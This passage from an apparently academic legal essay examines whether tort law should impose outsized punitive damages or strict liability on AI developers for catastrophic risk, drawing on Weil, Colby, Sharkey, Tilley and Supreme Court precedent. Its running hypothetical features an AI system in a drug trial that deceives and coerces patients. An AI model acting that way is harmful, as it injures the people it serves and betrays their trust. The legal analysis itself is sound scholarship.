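This makes the interpretation relevant to reform but does not help the purist much, because other considerations may outweigh the principles. Gardner lists familiar complaints about tort law, including the expense of litigation, the excessive caution it encourages, and the feeling it gives people that someone else must always be to blame. If such bad effects can count against keeping tort law at all, it is hard to see why good effects could never count in favour of changing it.

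The purist's best argument is that a rule bent for one purpose will spread to ordinary cases. Judges develop tort law by analogy, so a plaintiff whose injury has nothing to do with AI can cite a decision about an AI company. Weil's principle, that damages in a small accident should cover the expected harm from a larger one for which nobody could have collected, is not limited to AI.

Suppose a company worth $5 million owns a chemical warehouse with a one in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would do $500 million of damage. A worker is burned in a small leak, caused by a fault that could also have caused the explosion. The explosion's victims could have collected only $5 million, so the expected uncollectable harm is $495 million divided by 1,000, or $495,000. If the worker is the only plaintiff, Weil's principle would add that amount to his damages. If the company were worth $400 million,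 the principle would add only $100,000. The poorer company would therefore owe almost five times as much in extra damages for the same burns.

An economist might welcome this result, because companies with little to lose have the weakest incentive to be careful. A corrective justice theorist would object strongly to the worker's damages depending on how rich the company was. Weil has far larger disasters in mind, and courts could limit the rule to those, but they would need a reason to draw the line there. If courts extended the rule to ordinary claims, people suing over leaks and car crashes would have to argue about disasters that never happened.

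The history of tort law only partly supports this prediction. *MacPherson v. Buick* concerned a car wheel, and courts soon extended the duty of care it recognised to products of every kind. But they have mostly declined to extend the market-share rule in *Sindell* beyond the drug in that case. *MacPherson* also shows that extending a rule may improve the law.

Legislation would reduce the danger. A legislature can limit a statute to AI systems above a certain size, and judges would have little excuse for extending it to warehouses. Workers' compensation statutes changed the law for workplace accidents over a century ago, and negligence law continued to apply elsewhere. So the argument is much stronger against a court adopting Weil's plan on its own than against a legislature enacting it.

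It is also an argument about consequences. A purist who relies on it objects that the plan would damage a valuable practice, rather than that deterrence has no place in tort law. Someone else may reply that the damage is worth it if the plan makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Whether the stakes are large enough to settle the matter

Ramakrishnan agrees with purists about the core of tort doctrine, though he adds in *What Is a Tort?* that the law also "leverages this moralized doctrinal apparatus to serve larger societal ends". Yet his article on AI liability is mostly about preventing harm and preserving the benefits of AI. In a footnote, he gives three reasons for largely setting aside justice between the parties.

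One reason is that when the risks are as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and providing benefits may matter far more than justice between two litigants. Another is that legal doctrine and ordinary morality are both divided on when justice requires strict liability, so appealing to justice would not settle the question his article is about. He also argues that liability can harm people outside the lawsuit, for example by discouraging developers from releasing tools that the public needs to defend itself. He thinks this could be a good objection to a liability rule even if the only positive goal of tort law were justice between the parties.

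The argument from size is strong if one accepts the numbers. If overcharging AI companies halved a one in a million chance of human extinction, it would save an expected 4,000 of the eight billion people alive. Taking $50 billion from a company that does not owe it is a serious injustice, but most people would find it hard to give that injustice the same weight as 4,000 deaths.

But if the chance of extinction was one in ten billion to begin with, halving it would save an expected 0.4 of a life. That is still worth something, but it no longer outweighs everything else, and many ordinary safety measures would save more lives for less money. How far the stakes outweigh justice therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. The argument also does not apply to most of the lawsuits that AI companies face. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI concerns one teenager's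 death, and the size of other risks does not make justice between the family and the company less important.

Enormous stakes make preventing a catastrophe more important than a lawsuit, without making the lawsuit a good way to prevent one. A man may break into a boathouse to get a boat and save a drowning child. If there is already a boat on the beach, he no longer has that reason to break in, even though the child's life matters just as much. Similarly, the risk of catastrophe would not justify the overcharge if another policy could reduce that risk as much without overcharging anyone. Ramakrishnan does not use the argument to defend an award like Weil's. He favours negligence over strict liability, and wants regulation as well.

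Ramakrishnan's argument about outsiders does not depend on such large numbers. It need not conflict with Coleman's view that a man rushing a passenger to hospital must pay in full for hitting a pedestrian, however much good he did the passenger. Coleman was considering what a driver owes under an existing rule, while Ramakrishnan is asking which rule to have. A legislature could reject a liability rule because it would keep useful tools off the market, even though a court applying the rule should ignore the tools' benefits when it calculates a victim's damages.

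If harm to outsiders can be a reason to limit liability, it seems it should also be a reason to extend it. The people an AI catastrophe would kill are outsiders to the patient's lawsuit, just like the people who need a defensive tool. A purist could answer that driving a useful tool off the market makes people worse off, whereas failing to deter a reckless company merely leaves them unprotected. That difference matters to many people who believe in rights, but it matters less to someone deciding what the law should be, because legislators who knowingly keep a rule that leaves people in danger are responsible for that choice too.

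### When deterrence wrongs a litigant

On overdeterrence, Ramakrishnan cites the Oxford legal philosopher Sandy Steel. In *Deterrence in private law*, Steel (2022) asks what part deterrence could play in theories that justify liability by people's rights and duties instead of the overall consequences of liability. Such theories have generally not relied on deterrence.

According to Psarras and Steel, he argues that a good deterrent effect is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a rule of private law. But when several possible rules are each justified apart from their consequences, their deterrent effects can determine which one the law should adopt. He also thinks deterrence may influence the design of institutions in which people take on duties by choice.

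Any pluralist must decide what to do when tort law's goals conflict. *Legal Pluralism in Tort Law Theory* supports combining several goals and identifies this difficulty. Steel's answer is that justice between the parties determines which rules are acceptable, and deterrence may be a reason to choose one of them over another. Suppose that a court could fairly value the patient's pain at anything between $200,000 and $300,000. It could choose the higher figure to make developers more careful. But it could not award her $1.35 billion for that reason alone, because that would not be a fair estimate of her pain.

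Concern about deterrence might lead the law to wrong a litigant, either by denying a plaintiff compensation he deserves, for fear of discouraging something useful, or by charging a defendant more than he owes, in order to discourage something dangerous. New York's highest court arguably wronged the dead boy's father in *Lauer* by rejecting his claim partly for fear of the effects of allowing such claims. Weil's plan would charge the company more than it owes, at least if it owes only the patient's own losses.

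In a hypothetical AI example of the first kind, a small company makes a system that detects engineered viruses. Through the company's carelessness, the system has injured some hospital patients. Their claims would bankrupt the company, so a legislature bars the claims to keep the system available.

If the state bars the claims, a patient with $1 million of medical bills has no way to recover the money she is owed, because the state also forbids her to take it for herself. This weakens the argument that barring claims is less serious than overcharging a company on the grounds that the state takes nothing from the patients and only declines to help them.

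A more important difference is that an overcharge works only because the company loses the money, while the patients' loss serves no purpose. The virus detector stays available because its maker does not have to pay the patients, and it would stay available if the government compensated them instead. If the government refunded the overcharge, however, the company would have no more reason to be careful than before. In Kant's terms, overcharging uses the company as a means, while barring the claims need not use the patients in that way.

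But the patients had no say in whether they suffered injuries or lost their claims, whereas a developer can avoid the extra charge by keeping its system off the market, if a statute announces the charge in advance. This makes the charge a little more like the duties people take on by choice, where Steel gives deterrence more room. The resemblance is imperfect, since a developer that releases a system has not agreed to anything. Nor does a warning make every penalty fair, since a $10 million fine for parking on the pavement would be unjust even if the law had announced it in advance.

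So each of these measures needs a justification besides its good effects. A scheme that paid the patients in full might be enough to justify barring their claims. The most natural justification for charging a company more than the patient lost is that the company behaved badly. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, considers it almost undeniable that English law can make people pay compensation without their being morally to blame, but he finds blame's role in punitive liability fairly easy to explain. A developer that released a system knowing it might kill millions of people is in a poor position to complain about the extra charge. But Weil would also impose it on a developer that took every reasonable precaution, which has a much better complaint.

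## Whether punitive damages can rest on a catastrophe that did not happen

In American courts, a plaintiff must prove malice or recklessness before a jury may award punitive damages, so a careful developer is already protected from them. Malice means wanting to hurt someone, or something close to it. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A driver who sees a red light and speeds up because he is late is reckless, while one who does not notice the light is careless.

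States word the test for punitive damages differently. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, found that Arizona courts required malice and Florida courts required something worse than gross negligence, while a Utah statute accepted knowing and reckless indifference to other people's rights. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman through Instagram and YouTube. The American Enterprise reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Futrelle (2026), in *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI*, puts Meta's 2025 profit at roughly $165 million a day. The jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, and 70% of the $6 million total is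 less than forty minutes of profit at that rate.

An economist, who cares about a defendant's chance of escaping liability, would say that requiring malice or recklessness selects the wrong defendants for punitive damages. A carefully run farm that pollutes its neighbours' wells will pay no punitive damages, even if most of the neighbours cannot trace the pollution to it, because nobody there was reckless. But if a haulier orders a driver to ram a rival's gate in full view of a camera to delay a delivery, the court may add punitive damages, even though the rival is certain to sue and ordinary compensation would already make the haulier bear the full cost. Weil makes the same complaint and doubts that plaintiffs could prove malice or recklessness in most cases of harm from AI.

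The requirement is somewhat less arbitrary than this suggests, because people who know about a danger have a reason to hide it, so reckless defendants are probably harder to catch than careless ones. But that doesn't justify the requirement for AI catastrophe, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction, whether the developer had been reckless or had made an honest mistake.

Some courts award punitive damages in suits over defective products, where liability is strict, but these awards still depend on blame. Strict liability normally entitles the plaintiff only to compensation, and to get more she has to prove something worse than a defect. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell*, the 1967 case that Sharkey cites as the first of its kind in California, the company had falsified test results for a drug that gave people cataracts.

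Weil's plan could make recklessness easier to prove. Colby (2008), in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, reports Calabresi's observation that we want manufacturers to weigh the costs and benefits of safety but do not want to hear them defend a death on those grounds. A developer that took Weil's incentives seriously would write down the chance that its system kills everybody, put a price on eight billion lives, and compare the result with the expected benefits. If it then released the system and the system injured someone, the plaintiff's lawyer would read that analysis to the jury, and the developer would have more to explain than one that had never made the estimate.

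### Five Supreme Court cases

If a state dropped the requirement, the US Supreme Court would still limit the amount of punitive damages. The Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Court has used this rule to strike down punitive awards it considers grossly excessive. *Exxon* is the only one of the five main cases that the Court decided under maritime law instead.

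| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive award under review | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent back to Oregon |
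| *Exxon v. Baker* (2008) | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | 5 to 1 | Cut to $507.5 million |

*TXO* is the most encouraging case for Weil. An oil and gas company had agreed to pay royalties on land in West Virginia, then brought a baseless suit over who owned the rights, hoping to pay less. Defending that suit cost the other side $19,000. In upholding the $10 million award, the plurality compared it with the royalties, possibly several million dollars, that the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked.

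The same opinion borrowed an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by luck damages only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

Like the AI company in the drug trial, the gunman endangered a great many people and by luck did much less damage than he might have. Anyone who thinks the jury may punish him for what nearly happened accepts that unrealised risk can increase an award. But the example only partly supports Weil's position, because the gunman was reckless and could very easily have killed someone.

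The US Supreme Court was less generous in later cases. Ira Gore, a doctor in Alabama, bought a new BMW for about $40,000 and then discovered that the company had repainted it without telling him, which reduced its value by $4,000. The jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold nationwide, and Alabama's highest court halved the award. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining $2 million. It held that defendants must have fair notice of how severe a penalty they face, and that courts should consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the award to the actual or likely harm, and the fines available for similar conduct. It also held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in the states where they took place.

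*State Farm* arose from a crash that Curtis Campbell caused, which killed one man and disabled another. His insurer refused to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered and assured him that his assets were safe. When he lost at trial and owed far more, the insurer at first refused to pay the excess. The Campbells sued it for bad faith. The jury heard two months of evidence, much of it about the company's practices in other states, and awarded $145 million in punitive damages. Sharkey notes that the trial judge cut this to $25 million before Utah's Supreme Court restored it.

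The US Supreme Court said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that the limit might be one to one where compensatory damages are substantial. The Utah Supreme Court had pointed out that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000. On Polinsky and Shavell's theory, that would be a strong reason to multiply the damages. The US Supreme Court thought the low chance of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. They eventually received about $9 million in punitive damages.

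*Williams* concerned an Oregon man who died of lung cancer after smoking Philip Morris cigarettes for many years. His widow's lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state whom the company had hurt. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the suit, but it may consider the danger to them in deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Oregon's highest court then upheld the award again on a point of state law, and the US Supreme Court let it stand.

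The last of these cases arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court cut the award to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases of this kind to the amount of the compensatory damages. Its main concern was unpredictable awards, and it left open the possibility of higher awards where a defendant acts maliciously or is hard to catch. The decision does not bind state courts in ordinary tort suits, and Congress could change the rule.

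### What is left of $81 billion

*Williams* comes closest to barring an award for risk to the whole population. Its wording does not quite cover Weil's plan, because it concerns injuries to people outside the lawsuit and the AI company did not injure them. But if a jury may not punish Philip Morris for the deaths of other smokers, it would be surprising if it could punish an AI company for putting other people at risk without injuring them.

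The Court gave two reasons for its rule. The first was that the company could not defend itself against absent smokers, for example by showing that some of them knew the risks. This hardly matters for extinction, since everyone would die and almost nobody would have agreed to the risk. The second was that the jury would have to speculate about how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt. In an extinction case, the jury could easily establish both, but it would have to speculate about the probability of extinction, and a tenfold change in that probability changes the award almost tenfold.

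*TXO* helps the plan less than the gunman example suggests. In *Williams*, the Court said that the potential harm it had allowed juries to consider was potential harm to the plaintiff. So the man with the broken glasses can point out that the bullet might have killed him, but the danger to the rest of the crowd is only evidence of how badly the gunman behaved.

If the system considered earlier, with its $81 billion of expected harm, injured ten patients who each suffered $1 million of damage, the full charge would be 8,100 times their $10 million of compensatory damages. At a ratio of nine to one, they could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, about a tenth of 1% of the charge. That would cover only the expected harm from a one in 890 million chance of extinction.

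A generous court might also count the patients' own potential deaths. At $10 million a life, that would raise the base to about $100 million and the limit to $900 million. But the standard in *Gore* is harm that was likely to result, and a patient with a one in a million chance of dying was not likely to die. If the court multiplied the value of each life by the probability of death, the ten patients together would add about $100 to the base.

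The limit on punishing conduct in other states could also reduce the award. The Court has not said how that limit applies when a company in one state releases a system worldwide. If a California court could count only the danger to California's 39 million people, the expected harm would fall from $81 billion to roughly $400 million.

Weil's own example in Lawfare is more modest. A hundred participants in a trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Each would receive $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total, which is still 200 times the compensatory damages. Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples but notes that some precedents allow them.

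These limits would remove most of the plan's effect on incentives. For the $50 billion company that expects one deployment in ten to lead to a suit, the plan would add about $5 billion to expected costs without the limits, but only $9 million if punitive damages were limited to $90 million.

### A motel with bedbugs

Federal judges have not always treated nine to one as a ceiling on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, decided six months after *State Farm*, Posner upheld a ratio of about 37 to 1, and his reasoning in places resembles Polinsky and Shavell's.

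A brother and sister stayed at a Motel 6 in Chicago and woke up covered in bedbug bites. The motel had known about the bugs for two years. Its management had refused an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. It told desk clerks to call the bugs "ticks" if guests complained, and it put the plaintiffs in a room that its own records marked as unfit to rent until treated. The jury gave each of them $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages. Posner noticed that each plaintiff's total was $191,000 and that the motel had 191 rooms.

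He argued that compensation alone would not deter the motel. Its guests suffered small injuries and usually would not sue, and it could make money by hiding the infestation and continuing to rent rooms. If a wrongdoer is caught only half the time, he wrote, the court should punish him twice as heavily when he is caught.

So a respected court has used deterrence to set punitive damages, and the result does not look like a distortion. But Posner could reason this way because the plaintiffs had already proved that the motel was reckless. He was also considering other guests whom the bugs had bitten, whereas Weil's strangers are unharmed. He wrote four years before *Williams*, and a court today might worry that an award of $1,000 a room punished the motel for harming guests in the other rooms. Even at Posner's ratio, the ten patients would receive $372 million, less than half of 1% of the charge.

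### Whether a statute would help

If a legislature enacted Weil's rule, the statute would answer one constitutional objection, that defendants lack fair notice of the penalty. BMW could not have guessed that failing to disclose a paint job would cost it $2 million, but an AI developer could read the rule before releasing its system. The legislature could also authorise large civil penalties for the same conduct, so that a punitive award would not look disproportionate beside them.

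The Supreme Court has long allowed legislatures more freedom than juries in setting penalties. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway in Arkansas had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and a statute entitled them to penalties of $75 each. The Court upheld the penalties, though they were more than a hundred times the overcharge. It said that a legislature could fit the amount to "the public wrong rather than the private injury", even though the money went to the passengers, which is almost exactly the principle Weil's proposal needs.

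Lower courts still use the 1919 case to review damages fixed by statute. In 2012, a federal appeals court approved damages of $222,000, or $9,250 a song, against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. A legal download cost about a dollar. Her sharing could have cost the record companies more than one sale of each song, but a ratio in the thousands is possible when a legislature has authorized the damages.

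The copyright statute, however, sets a range for each work, so anyone can look up the maximum award per work. Under Weil's formula, a developer knows how a jury will calculate the award, but it could be $9 billion or $801 billion depending on which expert the jury believes about extinction. A schedule with fixed sums or an upper limit would give better notice but follow the actual risk less closely. If a legislature simply told juries to award punitive damages under the formula, judges would probably still review the awards as punitive damages, subject to *Williams* and the ratio limits.

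A statute could also abolish the recklessness requirement, but constitutional review might restore part of it. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said courts should presume that compensatory damages have made the plaintiff whole, and should award punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct was reprehensible enough to justify further sanctions. It listed recklessness about other people's safety as one sign of such conduct, and said an award is suspect if none of the signs is present. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would have a strong argument that its conduct showed none of them.

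### Whose wrong does the award punish?

Colby, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the limits in *Williams* follow from what punitive damages are. If he is right, they are more than an obstacle for lawyers to get around when applying Weil's proposal.

He starts by asking how a civil jury can punish a defendant who has none of the protections the Constitution guarantees in criminal cases, including proof beyond reasonable doubt and the right not to testify against himself. The Supreme Court describes punitive damages as serving the same purposes as criminal penalties, but he says it has avoided this question for more than a century.

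Colby argues that courts originally awarded punitive damages to punish a private wrong, the insult to the particular plaintiff, and he calls them a legal form of private revenge. He thinks a defendant needs the protections of criminal procedure only when he faces punishment on behalf of society. By the end of the twentieth century, juries were routinely using punitive damages for that purpose as well. In 2002, a California jury awarded one smoker $850,000 in compensatory damages and $28 billion in punitive damages, after her lawyer compared deaths from smoking with those in the attack on the Twin Towers. Colby thinks no sane legal system could impose such a penalty for harming one person. He accepts that it might be reasonable for harming millions, but objects that the company never had a criminal trial.

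Zipursky had reached a similar view from civil recourse theory. In "A Theory of Punitive Damages" (*Texas Law Review*, 2005), he argued that the victim of a wilful wrong has a right to be punitive as well as the ordinary right to be made whole. If a neighbour smashes a woman's fence to humiliate her, she may make him suffer for it as well as pay for the repair, within limits the court sets. Zipursky recognises that states also use punitive damages for public purposes, but he thinks this use resembles criminal law and calls for closer constitutional scrutiny.

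On either account, recklessness or malice is essential to the claim. It distinguishes an injury for which the victim can only seek compensation from an affront that entitles her to retaliate. This explains the law better than the economists do, and it fits the drug trial fairly well. If the company knew its system was likely to coerce patients and released it anyway, the patient could seek to punish it for treating her as expendable. Her lawyer could mention the risk to the human race, because a company willing to risk everybody's life plainly gave little thought to hers. But neither theory would let her collect $1.35 billion for the risk to humanity itself.

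It is harder to infer from this explanation that punitive damages may serve no other purpose. Calabresi complains that punitive damages have served several functions at once, and that a rule which makes sense for one of them becomes "dangerous, and almost silly" when judges apply it to the rest. Colby agrees that states should normally be free to combine purposes. But he compares punitive damages with a poll tax that raises revenue and also keeps poor people from voting. The state may raise the revenue, but it must do so without keeping them from voting.

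### A charge that is not a punishment

Colby agrees with economists that their version of punitive damages is not a punishment. He considers a deterrent penalty criminal only if it is meant to stop the conduct altogether, rather than to make people pay for the harm it does, and is aimed at everyone rather than just the defendant. The state wants to prevent all murders, so its penalties for murder are criminal. But it wants people to drive, so making drivers pay for the accidents they cause is not a punishment.

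Colby therefore concludes, unexpectedly, that *Williams* leaves states free to adopt the economists' charge. To do so, he suggests, a state should stop calling the money punitive damages and drop the requirement of a guilty state of mind. It should also keep lawyers from talking about retribution, and give jurors a formula with instructions to charge the defendant for the harm it causes and no more. Weil's plan comes close to following this advice, except that it still calls the money punitive damages.

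Colby discusses harm that a defendant did to people outside the suit, whereas a catastrophe that did not happen harmed nobody. This difference need not trouble an economist, but it might well trouble a judge, because nobody can check the estimated harm against anything that happened.

A developer could also object that the charge is effectively a ban, since a company worth $50 billion cannot pay $81 billion. Under Colby's test, the answer depends on the legislature's aim. The charge is a price if the formula correctly calculates the expected harm and the legislature would be content to let a company that could pay the charge carry on. But a legislature that thought no private company should run any risk of human extinction would be trying to stop the conduct, and Colby would then want a criminal trial.

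Other scholars reject this argument. Colby reports that Zipursky treats the charge economists propose as criminal rather than civil, and that several commentators read *Williams* as forbidding it. In response, Colby cites a 2001 footnote in which the Supreme Court said that a damages remedy aimed at economic efficiency would call for a different constitutional analysis. The footnote gives some support to a lawyer defending Weil's plan, but much less than a decision upholding an award would.

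Someone who worries about distorting tort law could find Colby's approach easier to accept than Weil's. It would reserve punitive damages for the wrong done to the plaintiff and openly treat any further amount as a public charge collected through her suit. But it is then very hard to explain why she should keep that charge.

### Sharkey's societal damages

Sharkey thinks that in many cases the plaintiff should not keep the punitive award. When a defendant has hurt many people and only one of them sues, a big punitive award is often an attempt to make up for harm to the others. She would make this purpose explicit by creating "societal damages" to compensate those other people. The money would go to them if the court could identify them, and otherwise to a fund that addressed the kind of harm they had suffered. Truth on the Market's *‘Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,’ by Catherine M.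 Sharkey* describes the present practice as covertly pursuing a public aim through a windfall to one plaintiff.

By Sharkey's count, eight states already took a share of punitive awards for public funds in 2003. In Iowa, a plaintiff keeps the punitive damages if the defendant aimed its conduct at her in particular, but most of the money goes to a state fund if she was only one of many possible victims.

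Courts have occasionally directed punitive damages to a public purpose without a statute. In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (2002), an insurer had cut off treatment for a woman dying of brain tumours. The Ohio Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages to $30 million, let her husband keep $10 million, and sent most of the rest to a cancer research fund in her name. *Dardinger* makes Weil's idea of paying for AI safety research out of punitive damages look much less strange. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2021) discusses similar funds set up by statute, by courts and through settlements.

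Sharkey's proposal also gives corrective justice theorists less to object to, because the money repairs harm the defendant actually did. They would still ask how a court can order payment to people who have not brought a claim and whose cases the defendant has had no chance to contest. In response to this concern, she suggests a second stage of the trial, with protections like those in a class action, in which many people sue together.

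Sharkey developed the idea for frauds and defective products, so applying it to AI catastrophe is an inference, and not a very promising one. She wants to compensate people for "real and identifiable" losses, and in the drug trial those people would include any patients who fell ill and did not sue. The eight billion people who were merely in danger lost nothing that a fund could restore. Her proposal suggests a possible use for the punitive damages Weil proposes, but no reason why the company owes them.

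A near miss could also cause losses to parties outside the lawsuit. Hospitals might have to suspend other trials that used the same system, and a government might spend $200 million checking whether similar systems were deceiving people. Sharkey's more diffuse category of harm might cover some of these costs, and a jury could estimate them from invoices. A company worth $50 billion could pay a $200 million bill, which is far less than $81 billion but more than twice the $90 million that the ratio limit allows in punitive damages.

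Judges have also tried offering to reduce punitive damages in exchange for safety measures. In *O'Gilvie v. International Playtex*, a Kansas jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages after a woman died of toxic shock syndrome. The trial judge offered to reduce the award if the company took its tampon off the market. It agreed, and he cut the award to $1.35 million. The withdrawal made people safer even if they had never heard of the case. The appeals court reversed the reduction because no law gave the judge the power to make that bargain. A legislature could give judges that power for AI systems, and a developer facing a very large award would then have a strong reason to withdraw a system that had nearly caused a disaster.

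## Whether strict liability for AI alone can be justified

Weil wants developers to pay for the injuries their AI systems cause, whether or not the developers were careless, even if no court ever charges them for a catastrophe that did not happen. American courts already apply this rule to blasting, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to the makers of some advanced AI systems.

### What counts as abnormally dangerous

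Courts often take their test from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) gives a court six factors to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
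- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An activity in common usage therefore fails the test however dangerous it is. But the test leaves out the activity's value to the community, so a developer could not avoid strict liability by pointing to the diseases its system might cure.

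A critic wrote that even Weil thought AI was very unlikely to qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil replied by quoting his own paper, which describes training and deploying frontier models as "clearly not activities of common usage", at least for now, because they need so much computing power. Under the Third Restatement, the main remaining question would then be how large the risk is.

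The point about computing power is weak because an activity can be in common usage even if few companies carry it out. The commentary on section 20 treats power lines this way, even if only one company in a town runs them, because they reach nearly everyone's home. A developer could say the same about a chatbot that half the town uses. Ramakrishnan adds that highly dangerous capabilities will probably spread as more companies in more countries learn to build such models. Weil's case would be stronger with a narrow definition of the activity. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* offers one when it suggests strict liability for training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". Most chatbots might then fall outside the rule.

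A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A court that multiplied likelihood by severity would surely call that risk highly significant, but one that wanted a record of injuries like dynamite's might not. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies on the admission by AI's creators that they do not know what their technology can do. The admission is decent evidence that care cannot eliminate the risk, but it does not show how large the risk is.

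Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers dangers in the activity itself, not dangers that come from other people's misconduct. For this reason, Oregon's highest court refused to hold a gun maker strictly liable in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985). The risk that a terrorist will use a model to design a virus would probably not count toward making the developer's activity abnormally dangerous, because the terrorist is not taking reasonable care. A system that goes wrong by itself fits the doctrine much better.

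Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother minks on a fur farm, and they killed their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of such harm is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. If frontier AI counted as abnormally dangerous because it may pursue goals its makers never intended, the patients in Weil's drug trial could claim under strict liability, but someone hurt by a routine software fault probably could not.

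### Making a careful defendant pay

Strict liability makes a demolition firm pay for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. Such a firm seems to have wronged nobody, so its liability is hard to explain for theorists who think tort law is about wrongs. In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) describes strict liability as a long-standing embarrassment to these theorists, who have mostly left the subject to economists.

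In a 2016 article, "The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability", Goldberg and Zipursky point out that many ordinary torts are strict in the sense that doing one's best is no defence, as in the case of the farmer with the hayrick. They accept that liability for abnormally dangerous activities sometimes involves no wrong at all, but they treat it as an odd and very narrow part of tort law.

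Civil recourse theory explains why victims of wrongs may sue. Liability without a wrong is an exception to the theory, so the theory gives no positive reason to extend such liability to frontier AI. But since the exception already covers blasting, the theory gives no strong reason to exclude frontier AI either.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains the exception in terms of corrective justice. Explosives and wild animals carry more risk than people normally impose on each other, so he regards keeping or using them as inherently tortious. On this account, a blaster commits a wrong by blasting near other people, however carefully he does it.

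Huberman does not think the use of autonomous machines counts as an abnormally dangerous activity. A self-driving car will probably be safer than the human driver it replaces, and it would be strange to call an activity that reduces accidents abnormally dangerous. This argument is convincing for cars, but it doesn't settle whether strict liability should apply to a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, because the clerks or recruiters it replaces never posed that risk.

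### Handing the job to a machine

Tilley argues that a careful defendant can still have done something wrong. She thinks tort law expects us to give each other human care. A driver who sees a child holding a ball near the road guesses that the child may run out, and slows down. Dynamite cannot adjust to people in this way once it is lit. In Tilley's view, a person who hands a task to something that cannot notice or adapt to other people has given up the ability to care for them, and this is a wrong even if the choice was reasonable and the risk was low.

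Under her theory, the liability rule for a technology depends on how it is used. If a car helps its driver to steer, the driver keeps control, and a court should ask whether he was negligent. If the car drives itself, its owner should pay for the injuries it causes without proof of negligence. She applies the same distinction to robot journalists that defame people and to facial recognition systems that lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

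A pedestrian might reasonably prefer a driverless car that hits half as many people to a human driver who cares about her. Tilley accepts that delegation can be efficient, but her theory still implies that the owner wrongs the pedestrian by choosing the safer car. The comparison with dynamite also fits less well now, because the system in Weil's drug trial is dangerous precisely because it understands patients well enough to deceive them. Tilley could fairly answer that understanding people is different from caring about them, but then the wrong is using something that does not care about people, rather than something that cannot notice them.

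She also leaves it uncertain who should pay. A drug company that bought the system and set it to recruiting patients has delegated a human task. The developer that trained and sold the system has not obviously done so, and Weil's plan mainly targets developers.

Huberman reaches a similar result without claiming that delegation is wrong. He points out that under existing law, if a machine's behaviour came from its own learning and nobody could have foreseen it, no human being has behaved wrongfully, and the victim is in much the same position as someone struck by lightning. He thinks this gap is unfair and proposes to fill it with vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay when a delivery driver carelessly hits someone on his round, even if the employer hired and trained him well. The machine would count as a legal agent but not a legal person, so it could act on a company's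 behalf but would have no rights or money of its own.

Under Huberman's rule, whoever deployed the machine pays only if the machine did something tortious. Lying to patients or coercing them would clearly qualify. A missed tumour is a harder case, because a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine that reads scans better than most radiologists. Sie wanted to leave such patients to a no-fault fund, and Huberman's rule might leave many of them there too.

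### Two patients and one missed tumour

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against strict liability for all AI harms. He says AI activities differ too much, since an AI treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He also thinks negligence and product liability will handle AI as they have handled earlier new technologies. Finally, he argues that even if a strict rule for AI harms alone were desirable, "no current theory of tort law could justify the bifurcated tort system" it would create.

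Applying the theories to two patients suggests that he is largely right. Each has a tumour that someone should ideally have found. A careful radiologist misses the first patient's tumour, and a carefully built AI system misses the second's. If strict liability applied only to AI, the second patient would recover full damages and the first would get nothing.

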